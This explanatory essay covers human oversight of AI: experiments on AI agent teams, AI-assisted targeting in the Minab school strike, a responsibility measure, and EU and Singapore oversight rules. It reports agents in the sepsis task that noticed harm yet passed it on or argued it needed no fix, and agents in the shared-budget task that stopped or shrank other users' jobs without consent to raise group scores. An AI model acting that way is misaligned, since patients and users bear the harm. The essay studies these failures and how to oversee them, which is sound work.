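Psychologists explain the bystander effect by diffusion of responsibility, a wider pattern in which members of a group each do less to prevent harm because others could act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard another student apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too.

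Researchers have now looked for something similar in teams of AI agents. These teams include no humans, so the results are at most indirect evidence about mixed teams.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

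No program could both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. That would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients. The agents therefore had to choose how many sepsis cases to miss to save money.

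Teams generally missed more patients than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a safe agent will stay safe in a team with copies of itself.

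To find the cause, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts of every run. It marked whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. It also marked whether an agent that noticed harm had passed the problem to someone else or argued that it did not need fixing. The model had to support every mark with a quotation from the transcript. The researchers then calculated how much of the single agent's lead remained after accounting for these behaviours.

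| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's lead over the team |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together the three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1, or 84 per cent, of the gap. This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers randomly assigned the form of the team but not the behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

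"Diffusion of responsibility" may also be a slightly misleading name. The students in the 1968 experiment all heard the seizure, but in the sepsis task an agent noticed harm in only about 27 per cent of ordinary team runs. Each coder had one part of the program and nobody had the job of checking the whole, which looks more like a badly organised division of labour than a crowd of bystanders. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. An agent that goes beyond its task can cause harm too, as PocketOS's agent did.

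Giving one agent the missing job of safety lead helped most. The team's score rose by 26.4 points when the project manager named a safety lead who could change any file, and by 31.8 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, which put the team ahead of the single agent. The specification alone raised the score by 15.2 points. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

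Several other remedies did not reliably work. Neither having agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, nor telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system closed the gap. A group chat helped some models but not others. In the news task, even the safety lead made little difference alone, though the lead and the document together closed about two thirds of the gap.

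A high safety score does not always mean a good outcome, because a program that treats every patient for sepsis catches every case but also treats patients who don't have it. The experiment uses the single agent's choice as its standard, which one could reasonably dispute. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

### One agent for each person

The agents in the sepsis task had the same goals, but in an office, each employee may have an agent that follows only that employee's instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios and five models. Again there were no human members, and written requests stood in for the users.

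In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they could not. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

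Another set took place in a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 85 per cent. The team usually had the information it needed even when it failed to book a patient in time. In 80 per cent of these failures, at least one agent had, by the end, all the facts that made the case urgent, and in 57 per cent the agent dealing with the patient had them all when it last acted.

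Timing mattered more when agents arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, by its own user or another agent, but the request reached its working context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers then reran cases that had failed. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 46 per cent of reruns with no other change. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised this to 73 per cent, while allowing only a lead agent to place the order raised it only to 47 per cent.

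A lead did improve the results with the shared budget, where the team had struggled because no agent set priorities for the group. One remedy is therefore unlikely to suit every team. An office that puts someone in charge may still place the wrong order if that person has not read the latest message.

A better group result can also leave individual users worse off. With the shared budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher, so a company that looked only at the total would reward this behavior. A coordinator does not remove this conflict of interests, because it must also decide whose work to drop, and the user who loses out has no separate agent to object.

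### How far the results carry over

Hemmatian and colleagues sort findings about groups into those that seem to hold for people and AI systems alike, those that need revising for mixed groups, and those that are new. They expect pressure to conform in all kinds of groups. They think findings about group size need revising, because a mixed team can usefully grow only while its human members can still check what the agents produce. A few well-placed AI agents can help people coordinate, but trust and shared understanding tend to fall once people are in the minority.

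By that reasoning, the problem of unread messages probably carries over, since people also act before they have read everything. The tendency to stay within an assigned task is less likely to, because agents do so largely as a result of being trained to follow instructions. People have consciences, and they can lose their reputations and jobs, so one human member might ask the question that eight coding agents left to someone else. But a person might equally assume that the agents had already checked.

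*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* offers one anecdote in favour of the second possibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) provides evidence against it. After a moral failure by their team, people paired with an AI system rated their own responsibility at 47.81 on average, compared with 40.81 for people paired with another person. This counts against the idea that people will always shift responsibility to a machine. However, the ratings were given after the failure, and people who felt more responsible then may not have checked more carefully beforehand.

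*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) comes closer to studying a mixed team, but the people were simulated. Across 1,482 sessions, extra collaborators could make results worse when the team had no structure for coordinating them. A shared memory and a rule that a particular member must approve certain actions improved performance, most clearly in teams of three. This agrees with the result for the safety lead, though real people might approve actions without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did.

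A more direct test would keep the sepsis task and its nine positions but put a person in one of them, first as an ordinary coder and then as safety lead. If the person made a difference only as safety lead, the position would matter more than having a human in the team. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for running live experiments with any number of people and AI agents, so this comparison is now practical.

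### When AI improves a team's work

Teams may still be better off with AI. In the best-known field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. The experiment took place in 2024, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it remains good evidence that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes.

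The product-idea result does not show synergy, because no AI system worked alone on the task. In clinical data from *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), for example, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but not better than the model alone.

The Procter & Gamble result may also tempt managers to replace a pair of employees with one person and an AI system. The product ideas might be just as good, but the company would lose a second person who knew how the ideas came about and could object to them.

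Later field experiments examined in more detail how people work with AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, some of whom supervised an AI agent's chats while handling other chats themselves. For chats the agent could take, they earned the same whether the agent or a person handled them, so they had no direct financial reason to take one over. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), all 388 participants, employees of the clothing retailer Gap, had the same AI tool, but only some pairs had to follow a set procedure for using it together. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the process, which Kasparov emphasized.

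### What to record about a team

A study of one user and one AI assistant can measure how good the assistant's answers are and whether the user accepts them, but not whether influence passes from one person to another. Riedl and colleagues found such influence by listening to a later conversation between people. A company could look for it in a similar way, by randomly varying an agent's wording between teams and comparing how the members then talk among themselves.

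Who checks whom, and what they look at, also matters. Suppose two reviewers each miss an error 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. Now suppose both rely on an agent's summary that leaves out the error 10 per cent of the time. Both miss every error the summary leaves out and perform as before on the rest, so both miss 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 per cent of errors. More than three times as many errors now get past the same two reviewers. Studying either reviewer alone would show the miss rate rising from 20 to 28 per cent, but not how much less the second reviewer contributes.

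A team's average result can hide who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a choice between two roads. In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey took 71 minutes, but the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. If those agents had been travelling on behalf of customers, the customers would have borne the delay.

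Unresolved warnings are especially easy to miss, because an agent can reply to a message without solving the problem. Suppose a team posts 100 warnings a month in its chat, both before and after an agent joins.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings posted | 100 | 100 |
| Warnings that get any reply or reaction | 85 | 98 |
| Problems fixed by a person | 76 | 52 |
| Problems fixed by the agent | 0 | 15 |
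| Problems left unfixed | 24 | 33 |

With the agent, the team leaves nine more problems unfixed. The agent fixes 15 itself, but people fix 24 fewer because they see a reaction and assume that someone has taken over. A survey that asked whether people got a response would still show an improvement of 13 points.

The count becomes less reliable if people stop posting warnings where the agent can read them. If they move 30 of the 100 warnings to private channels, the team chat log will show fewer warnings and possibly fewer failures. The company would have to start from the problems that later came to light and find out who knew about each one, whom they told, and whether it was then anyone's job to fix it.

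## Human approval in AI-assisted military targeting

The agents in office teams had influence without authority, whereas the worry in military targeting is that people may keep their authority but lose their influence. The US military says that people decide what to attack and when. But by the time an officer is asked to approve a strike, software may have found the target, ranked it, proposed a weapon and drafted the legal case for the attack.

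### From sensor data to a strike

The main American system for AI-assisted targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by the data analytics company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one display, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. It also reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, which is built into Maven, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

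The military calls this process the kill chain. Traditionally, intelligence analysts and imagery specialists study a site, targeting staff decide how it fits the operation's aims, lawyers review the proposal, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews, so lawyers and commanders work largely from material that has passed through it. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

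The software also misidentifies objects. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer who looks at the same image may notice that a "launcher" is really a lorry, but will find it much harder to notice that the file on a building is ten years out of date, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### The strike on the school in Minab

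The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 168, most of them children.

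The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a wall separated it from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

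Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described these events to Bloomberg anonymously and blamed an accumulation of small failures. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian deaths, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine.

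Palantir replies that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials cited by Military Times also blame people, because people had maintained the outdated data. Maven may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which shows that such a check was possible but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

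How much AI contributed, if at all, is also disputed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that published accounts do not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. He said his company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had obeyed it. But he also said that Anthropic had no access to information about exactly how the military used its models, so the company could not check this.

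Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed staff. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He argues that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies existing military tasks. If one target in 200 is wrongly identified, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes a mistake every other day. At the same error rate, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day makes five mistakes daily.

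On the published evidence, no one person had the knowledge, power and time to prevent the Minab strike, all of which individual control requires. The analyst knew that the site had changed and had years to act, but the analyst's note did not lead to a correction in the targeting database. The commanders had the power to remove the target but apparently did not know it was a school. The civilian-harm specialists might have discovered this, but planners did not involve them.

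A full account would have to come from the Pentagon. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked it whether a person had verified the target, and Centcom's commander ordered an investigation. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it as of 26 November.

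Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that United Nations investigators did not wait for the Pentagon and in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. That finding concerns what people failed to check, regardless of the software they used.

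### How long a reviewer has

The number of people who reviewed the targets in Iran is unknown, and the time available for each target is proportional to it. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working the same hours would have about 14 minutes per target, and fifty would have 72. If the fifty each worked an eight-hour shift instead, they would have 24 minutes per target. Three separate reviews of every target would reduce that to 8 minutes per review.

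The figure of 86 seconds therefore illustrates the scale of the task and does not estimate the actual review time. Staff also prepared the first day's targets before the war began, so they could spread the reviews over several days. That is harder once fighting has started and new targets keep appearing. The 13,000 targets struck by 6 April average about 340 a day, which would give a single reviewer just over four minutes for each.

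Adding reviewers does not help at a step where one person must approve everything. If fifty analysts share the targets but one commander must approve them all in a day, the commander still has 86 seconds per target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

More time helps only if the reviewer can look beyond the file. The Minab record said the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, and an hour spent rereading it would not have changed that. To discover the mistake, the reviewer needed a recent satellite image or the school's website. If such a check took half an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours. Centcom's former civilian-harm team of ten could have done this in just over six working days, but its one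 remaining member would have needed 63. Bloomberg notes that it is unclear whether the team's usual checks would have raised doubts about Minab. Still, the calculation suggests that cutting the team could matter more than a few minutes gained or lost at the final approval.

### Meaningful human control

Governments have responded to worries about AI weapons by promising to keep people involved. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and other organisations have called for "meaningful human control", a phrase that governments and scholars interpret in different ways. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

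Tracking means that a system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system here includes the staff and their procedures as well as the software. In targeting, the presence of children is a decisive reason not to attack, so a barracks that becomes a school should come off the target list. The Minab site stayed on the list for years after it had changed, so the system did not track the fact that mattered most. Tracking can fail in this way even if the software works correctly and a person approves every strike.

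A military could measure tracking in an exercise by entering 50 real schools and hospitals into a test database under old military labels, then counting how many its staff and software remove before approval. If they remove 40, the system has tracked the relevant fact in 80 per cent of cases. Repeating the exercise with Palantir's new function switched on would show how much the function helps. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but it is hard to judge how well it works without knowing how many it missed.

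Tracing requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and what effects it is likely to have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An officer's signature alone does not meet this condition, since an officer who approves a target in the mistaken belief that Maven detects outdated records does not understand what Maven can do.

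The companies do not clearly satisfy the condition either. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data, and Anthropic does not know how the military used its models. The leaders who set the pace of the assault and cut the civilian-harm teams are the most likely to satisfy it, if they understood how these decisions would weaken the checks on targets. The published accounts do not show whether they did. Searching the whole chain at least makes it less likely that the operator nearest to the strike will take all the blame.

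Tracing is easier to satisfy than individual control because the person who understands the system doesn't have to be able to stop a particular strike. A general might understand months before a war that a procedure will sometimes lead to strikes on the wrong building, and accept that risk. One could trace a later mistake to the general even if nobody on the day knew enough to prevent it. Tracing therefore helps identify who should answer for a decision, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can still change it.

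*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, adds that people must be able to contest what a system does. The analyst who noticed changes at Minab could record an observation but had no effective way to contest the site's classification. Longo also warns that organisations tend to turn principles such as human control into logs, reviews and formal authorisations, which may document control that people don't actually have. Amodei's principle guarantees only nominal oversight. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warns that faster targeting could reduce the decision to a "rubber stamp".

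The next systems may be harder to supervise. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) notes that such agents choose which sources to consult. A commander may see a good summary of three databases without knowing that a fourth contains a warning. The paper reviews 240 testing practices but leaves open how to show that people can supervise these systems, because that requires experiments with human operators.

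### A measure of the reviewer's contribution

One way to tell a real decision from a rubber stamp is to ask how well the machine's recommendation predicts what the person decides. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a number. If *Y* is the machine's input and *Z* is the final decision, then

the person's contribution = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

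*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*Z*) is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all possible decisions, where *p* is the probability of each decision. If a reviewer approves half of all proposals, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the machine's recommendation. The score is 0 if the reviewer always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision, because all of it remains.

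In a hypothetical example, a machine examines 1,000 possible targets and recommends striking 500 and sparing 500. A reviewer overrules it in 2 per cent of cases, reversing as many recommendations to strike as to spare. The final decisions are still evenly split, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.14, which is also the score. A reviewer who overrules the machine in 20 per cent of cases, again equally in both directions, scores about 0.72.

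The higher score does not mean better judgement. Suppose the machine is wrong about 20 of the 1,000 targets, ten in each direction, and we compare five reviewers.

| What the reviewer does | Score | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 20 |
| Corrects exactly the 20 errors | 0.14 | 0 |
| Overrules 200 recommendations at random | 0.72 | about 212 |
| Tosses a coin for each target | 1 | about 500 |
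| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 | 980 |

The reviewer who overrules 200 recommendations at random can expect to correct 4 errors and introduce 196 new ones, yet scores five times as high as the perfect reviewer. The score measures how much of the variation in decisions the machine's advice leaves unexplained. This is a kind of influence, but the score doesn't show whether the influence improved the decisions. It also misses some influence, since the person in the last row reverses every recommendation, which changes every outcome, and still scores 0.

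The score also depends on which cases it includes. Suppose Maven examines 10,000 sites and recommends striking 1,000 of them. The reviewer sees only those 1,000 and refuses three. Because the recommendation is "strike" for every site on this list, it doesn't help predict which three the reviewer will refuse. The score is therefore 1, which would suggest complete human control. If the score also includes the 9,000 sites that Maven left out and nobody added back, it falls to about 0.006. Using the measure in targeting requires records of what the software filtered out as well as what it proposed.

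Douer and Meyer apply their model to a simplified weapon system in which a machine and a person both try to distinguish targets from objects that resemble them. They assume the person is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive to the difference as the person, the person's contribution falls below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The person's contribution rises if the person and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently. For example, an officer who considers civilian deaths much worse than the designers assumed has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

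The model also assumes that the person and the machine observe different features of the target, such as its appearance and its electronic signals. A reviewer who reads the same outdated record as the software has no independent information. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute most when they have their own sources, which is a good reason to give reviewers recent images and direct contact with analysts.

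The model's most serious omission for targeting is how much time a person has to decide. It gives the same score to a system that fires only if a person approves and to one that fires unless a person objects. This makes sense if the person always has time to decide. But if 100 targets come up too late for anyone to examine, the system that requires approval strikes none of them, while the one that fires unless someone objects strikes all 100. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to measure how much any one person contributed to the strike on Minab.

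### How people rate their own contribution

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts and whether they notice how much they contribute. In the first of two experiments, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the rectangle as defective.

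For half the students, good and defective items overlapped so much in length that they were hard to tell apart. Each student worked with a weak machine that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and a strong one that classified 87 per cent correctly.

| Student's task | Machine | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
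| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for students with the hard task and the strong machine, who contributed almost four times as much as predicted. They overestimated their own ability and, like the club player with the chess engine, would have done better to follow the machine every time. Raising a reviewer's contribution for its own sake could therefore lead to more mistakes.

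The students then answered questions about how much they had relied on the machine, which Douer and Meyer converted into a rating of their own contribution from 1 to 7. Students with the hard task rated it at 4.3 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the strong one, while those with the easier task rated it at 4.9 and 3.9. The ratings closely followed the measured contributions, with a correlation of 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own share quite accurately. This is good evidence that people notice when a better machine takes over more of the decision, but weaker evidence that any one person can judge their own share, because the correlation compares only six group averages across the two experiments.

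The ratings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much people had actually contributed. In the second experiment, 30 students used two machines that were equally able to tell good items from defective ones, but one had a much lower threshold for showing a red light. It caught nearly every defect but also gave a red light to 65 per cent of the good items. The students rated this machine's ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the other. Their measured contribution was 85 per cent with this machine and 43 per cent with the other, and they also rated their own contribution higher with this one. Its red light was right only half the time, so it was reasonable to rely on it less, but the students seem to have mistaken its caution for a lack of ability.

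They also rated another person in the same position about as responsible as themselves. If officers judge the same way, a commander who thinks highly of Maven may expect little of the staff who check its targets, as may the staff themselves.

The students in the experiment saw after every decision whether they had been right, and they had 50 practice items with each machine. This gave them a fair chance to learn how good the machine was and when to overrule it. People who approve targets, by contrast, may never find out that a building was misidentified. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine gave it. For its reviewers to learn as the students did, a military would have to investigate what each strike had hit and report the result to the people who approved it.

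## Laws that require a person to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in many civilian decisions, such as whom to hire or admit to a university. It does not cover military systems. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI meant for use in employment, education, policing or the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 14 sets out how providers, the companies that supply these systems, must make oversight possible, and Article 26 sets out what deployers, the organisations that use them, must then do.

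### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* begins by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

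The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using the system in a particular case, disregard, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction, for example, has halted but is not in a safe state.

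Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers. The deployer decides how many cases a person reviews and how fast, which probably affects the bias more than a warning from the provider does.

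A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds much less if both people rely on the same summary. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

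The abilities listed in Article 14 cover two of the three conditions for individual control in some detail. Being able to understand and interpret the system gives a person knowledge, and being able to override and stop it gives them power. The list does not mention the third condition, time, or how many systems one person may oversee.

### What deployers must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must inform workers before using such a system at the workplace,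 and deployers must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Deployers may otherwise organise oversight as they like, so an employer may assign one person to supervise twenty agents.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to adapt to technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished. The amendment also weakened a separate training duty, so companies must now take measures to help their staff learn enough about AI but no longer have to ensure that they do.

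### Singapore's checks on the overseer

Singapore chose guidance that organisations can use now. The digital development ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an agent deletes data, sends a message outside the organisation or makes a payment. It also recommends a check when an agent behaves unusually, for example by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median.

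The framework divides responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, security staff and users. It also covers what to do when nobody is free to answer, a problem Waymo's cars had in the San Francisco power cut. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

The main difference from Article 14 is that IMDA tells organisations to audit whether their overseers are effective, and suggests how. A reviewer who answers very quickly or rarely overrides the agents may be approving everything without looking. An organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

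The coding experiment gives some support for measuring response time, since people who fixed a hidden defect took almost twice as long as those who missed it. The override rate is a risky target, because a reviewer can raise it by overruling the machine at random, as in the example of the 1,000 military targets. If agents are wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a manager expects reviewers to override 5 per cent, most of the overrides have to be mistakes. Comparing reviewers with their colleagues can also mislead, because a reviewer who reads each case will be the outlier if the other nine approve each case in six seconds.

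### One recruiter and twenty agents

Suppose a retailer buys twenty AI agents to screen job applications and assigns one recruiter to supervise them. The agents' purpose falls within employment, one of the fields the Act lists for high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that not every AI agent is a high-risk system under the Act. The vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had built the agents itself, it would have both sets of duties.

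Each agent assesses 12 applications an hour, so the twenty agents assess 1,920 in an eight-hour day. They shortlist one applicant in ten and reject the rest. If the recruiter checked every application, she would have 15 seconds for each. If a careful check takes five minutes, she can do 96 a day, or 5 per cent of the total. Twenty agents therefore far exceed her fan-out if every decision needs a check.

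The recruitment software company X0PA, one of the case studies in Singapore's framework, requires human approval at shortlisting and at the final selection. If the recruiter follows this example and reviews only the 192 shortlisted applicants, she has two and a half minutes for each, but she never sees the 1,728 whom the agents rejected. X0PA trains its users to expect mistakes about people with unusual careers or little recorded history, and some of these people will be among the rejected. An interviewer may notice that a shortlisted applicant is unsuitable, but won't meet the good applicants whom the agents rejected.

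She could instead use half her checks on rejected applicants chosen at random. If 3 per cent of the rejections are wrong, there are about 52 wrong rejections a day, and her 48 checks will find only one or two of them. But after 20 working days she will have checked 960 rejections, enough to estimate the agents' error rate on rejections to within about one percentage point. The retailer can then decide whether to suspend the agents, which Article 26 may oblige it to do.

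| Duty | Who can meet it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the agents' limits and interpret their scores | The vendor explains them and the retailer trains the recruiter | She finds the errors in a set of applications with known answers |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The vendor and the retailer | She finds as many planted errors at the end of the day as at the start |
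| Override decisions | The recruiter, if rejections wait for her | A log of rejected applicants she restored and whether she was right |
| Stop the agents | The vendor builds the control and the recruiter uses it | A timed drill after which no agent sends another letter |
| Give the overseer competence, authority and support | The retailer | Written power to halt screening without a manager's consent, and a limit on her workload |
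| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | The retailer | An error rate from random checks and a threshold for suspension |
| Keep logs and inform staff and applicants | The retailer | The logs and the notices |

All of these duties can be met, even those that depend on the recruiter, who cannot check 95 per cent of the decisions. Much of the evidence also takes more effort to produce than companies may expect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to offer an organisational chart to prove that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart would show only that the recruiter has the job, which is nominal oversight.

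### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that staff keep the discretion to override the machine, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably do what the rules expect.

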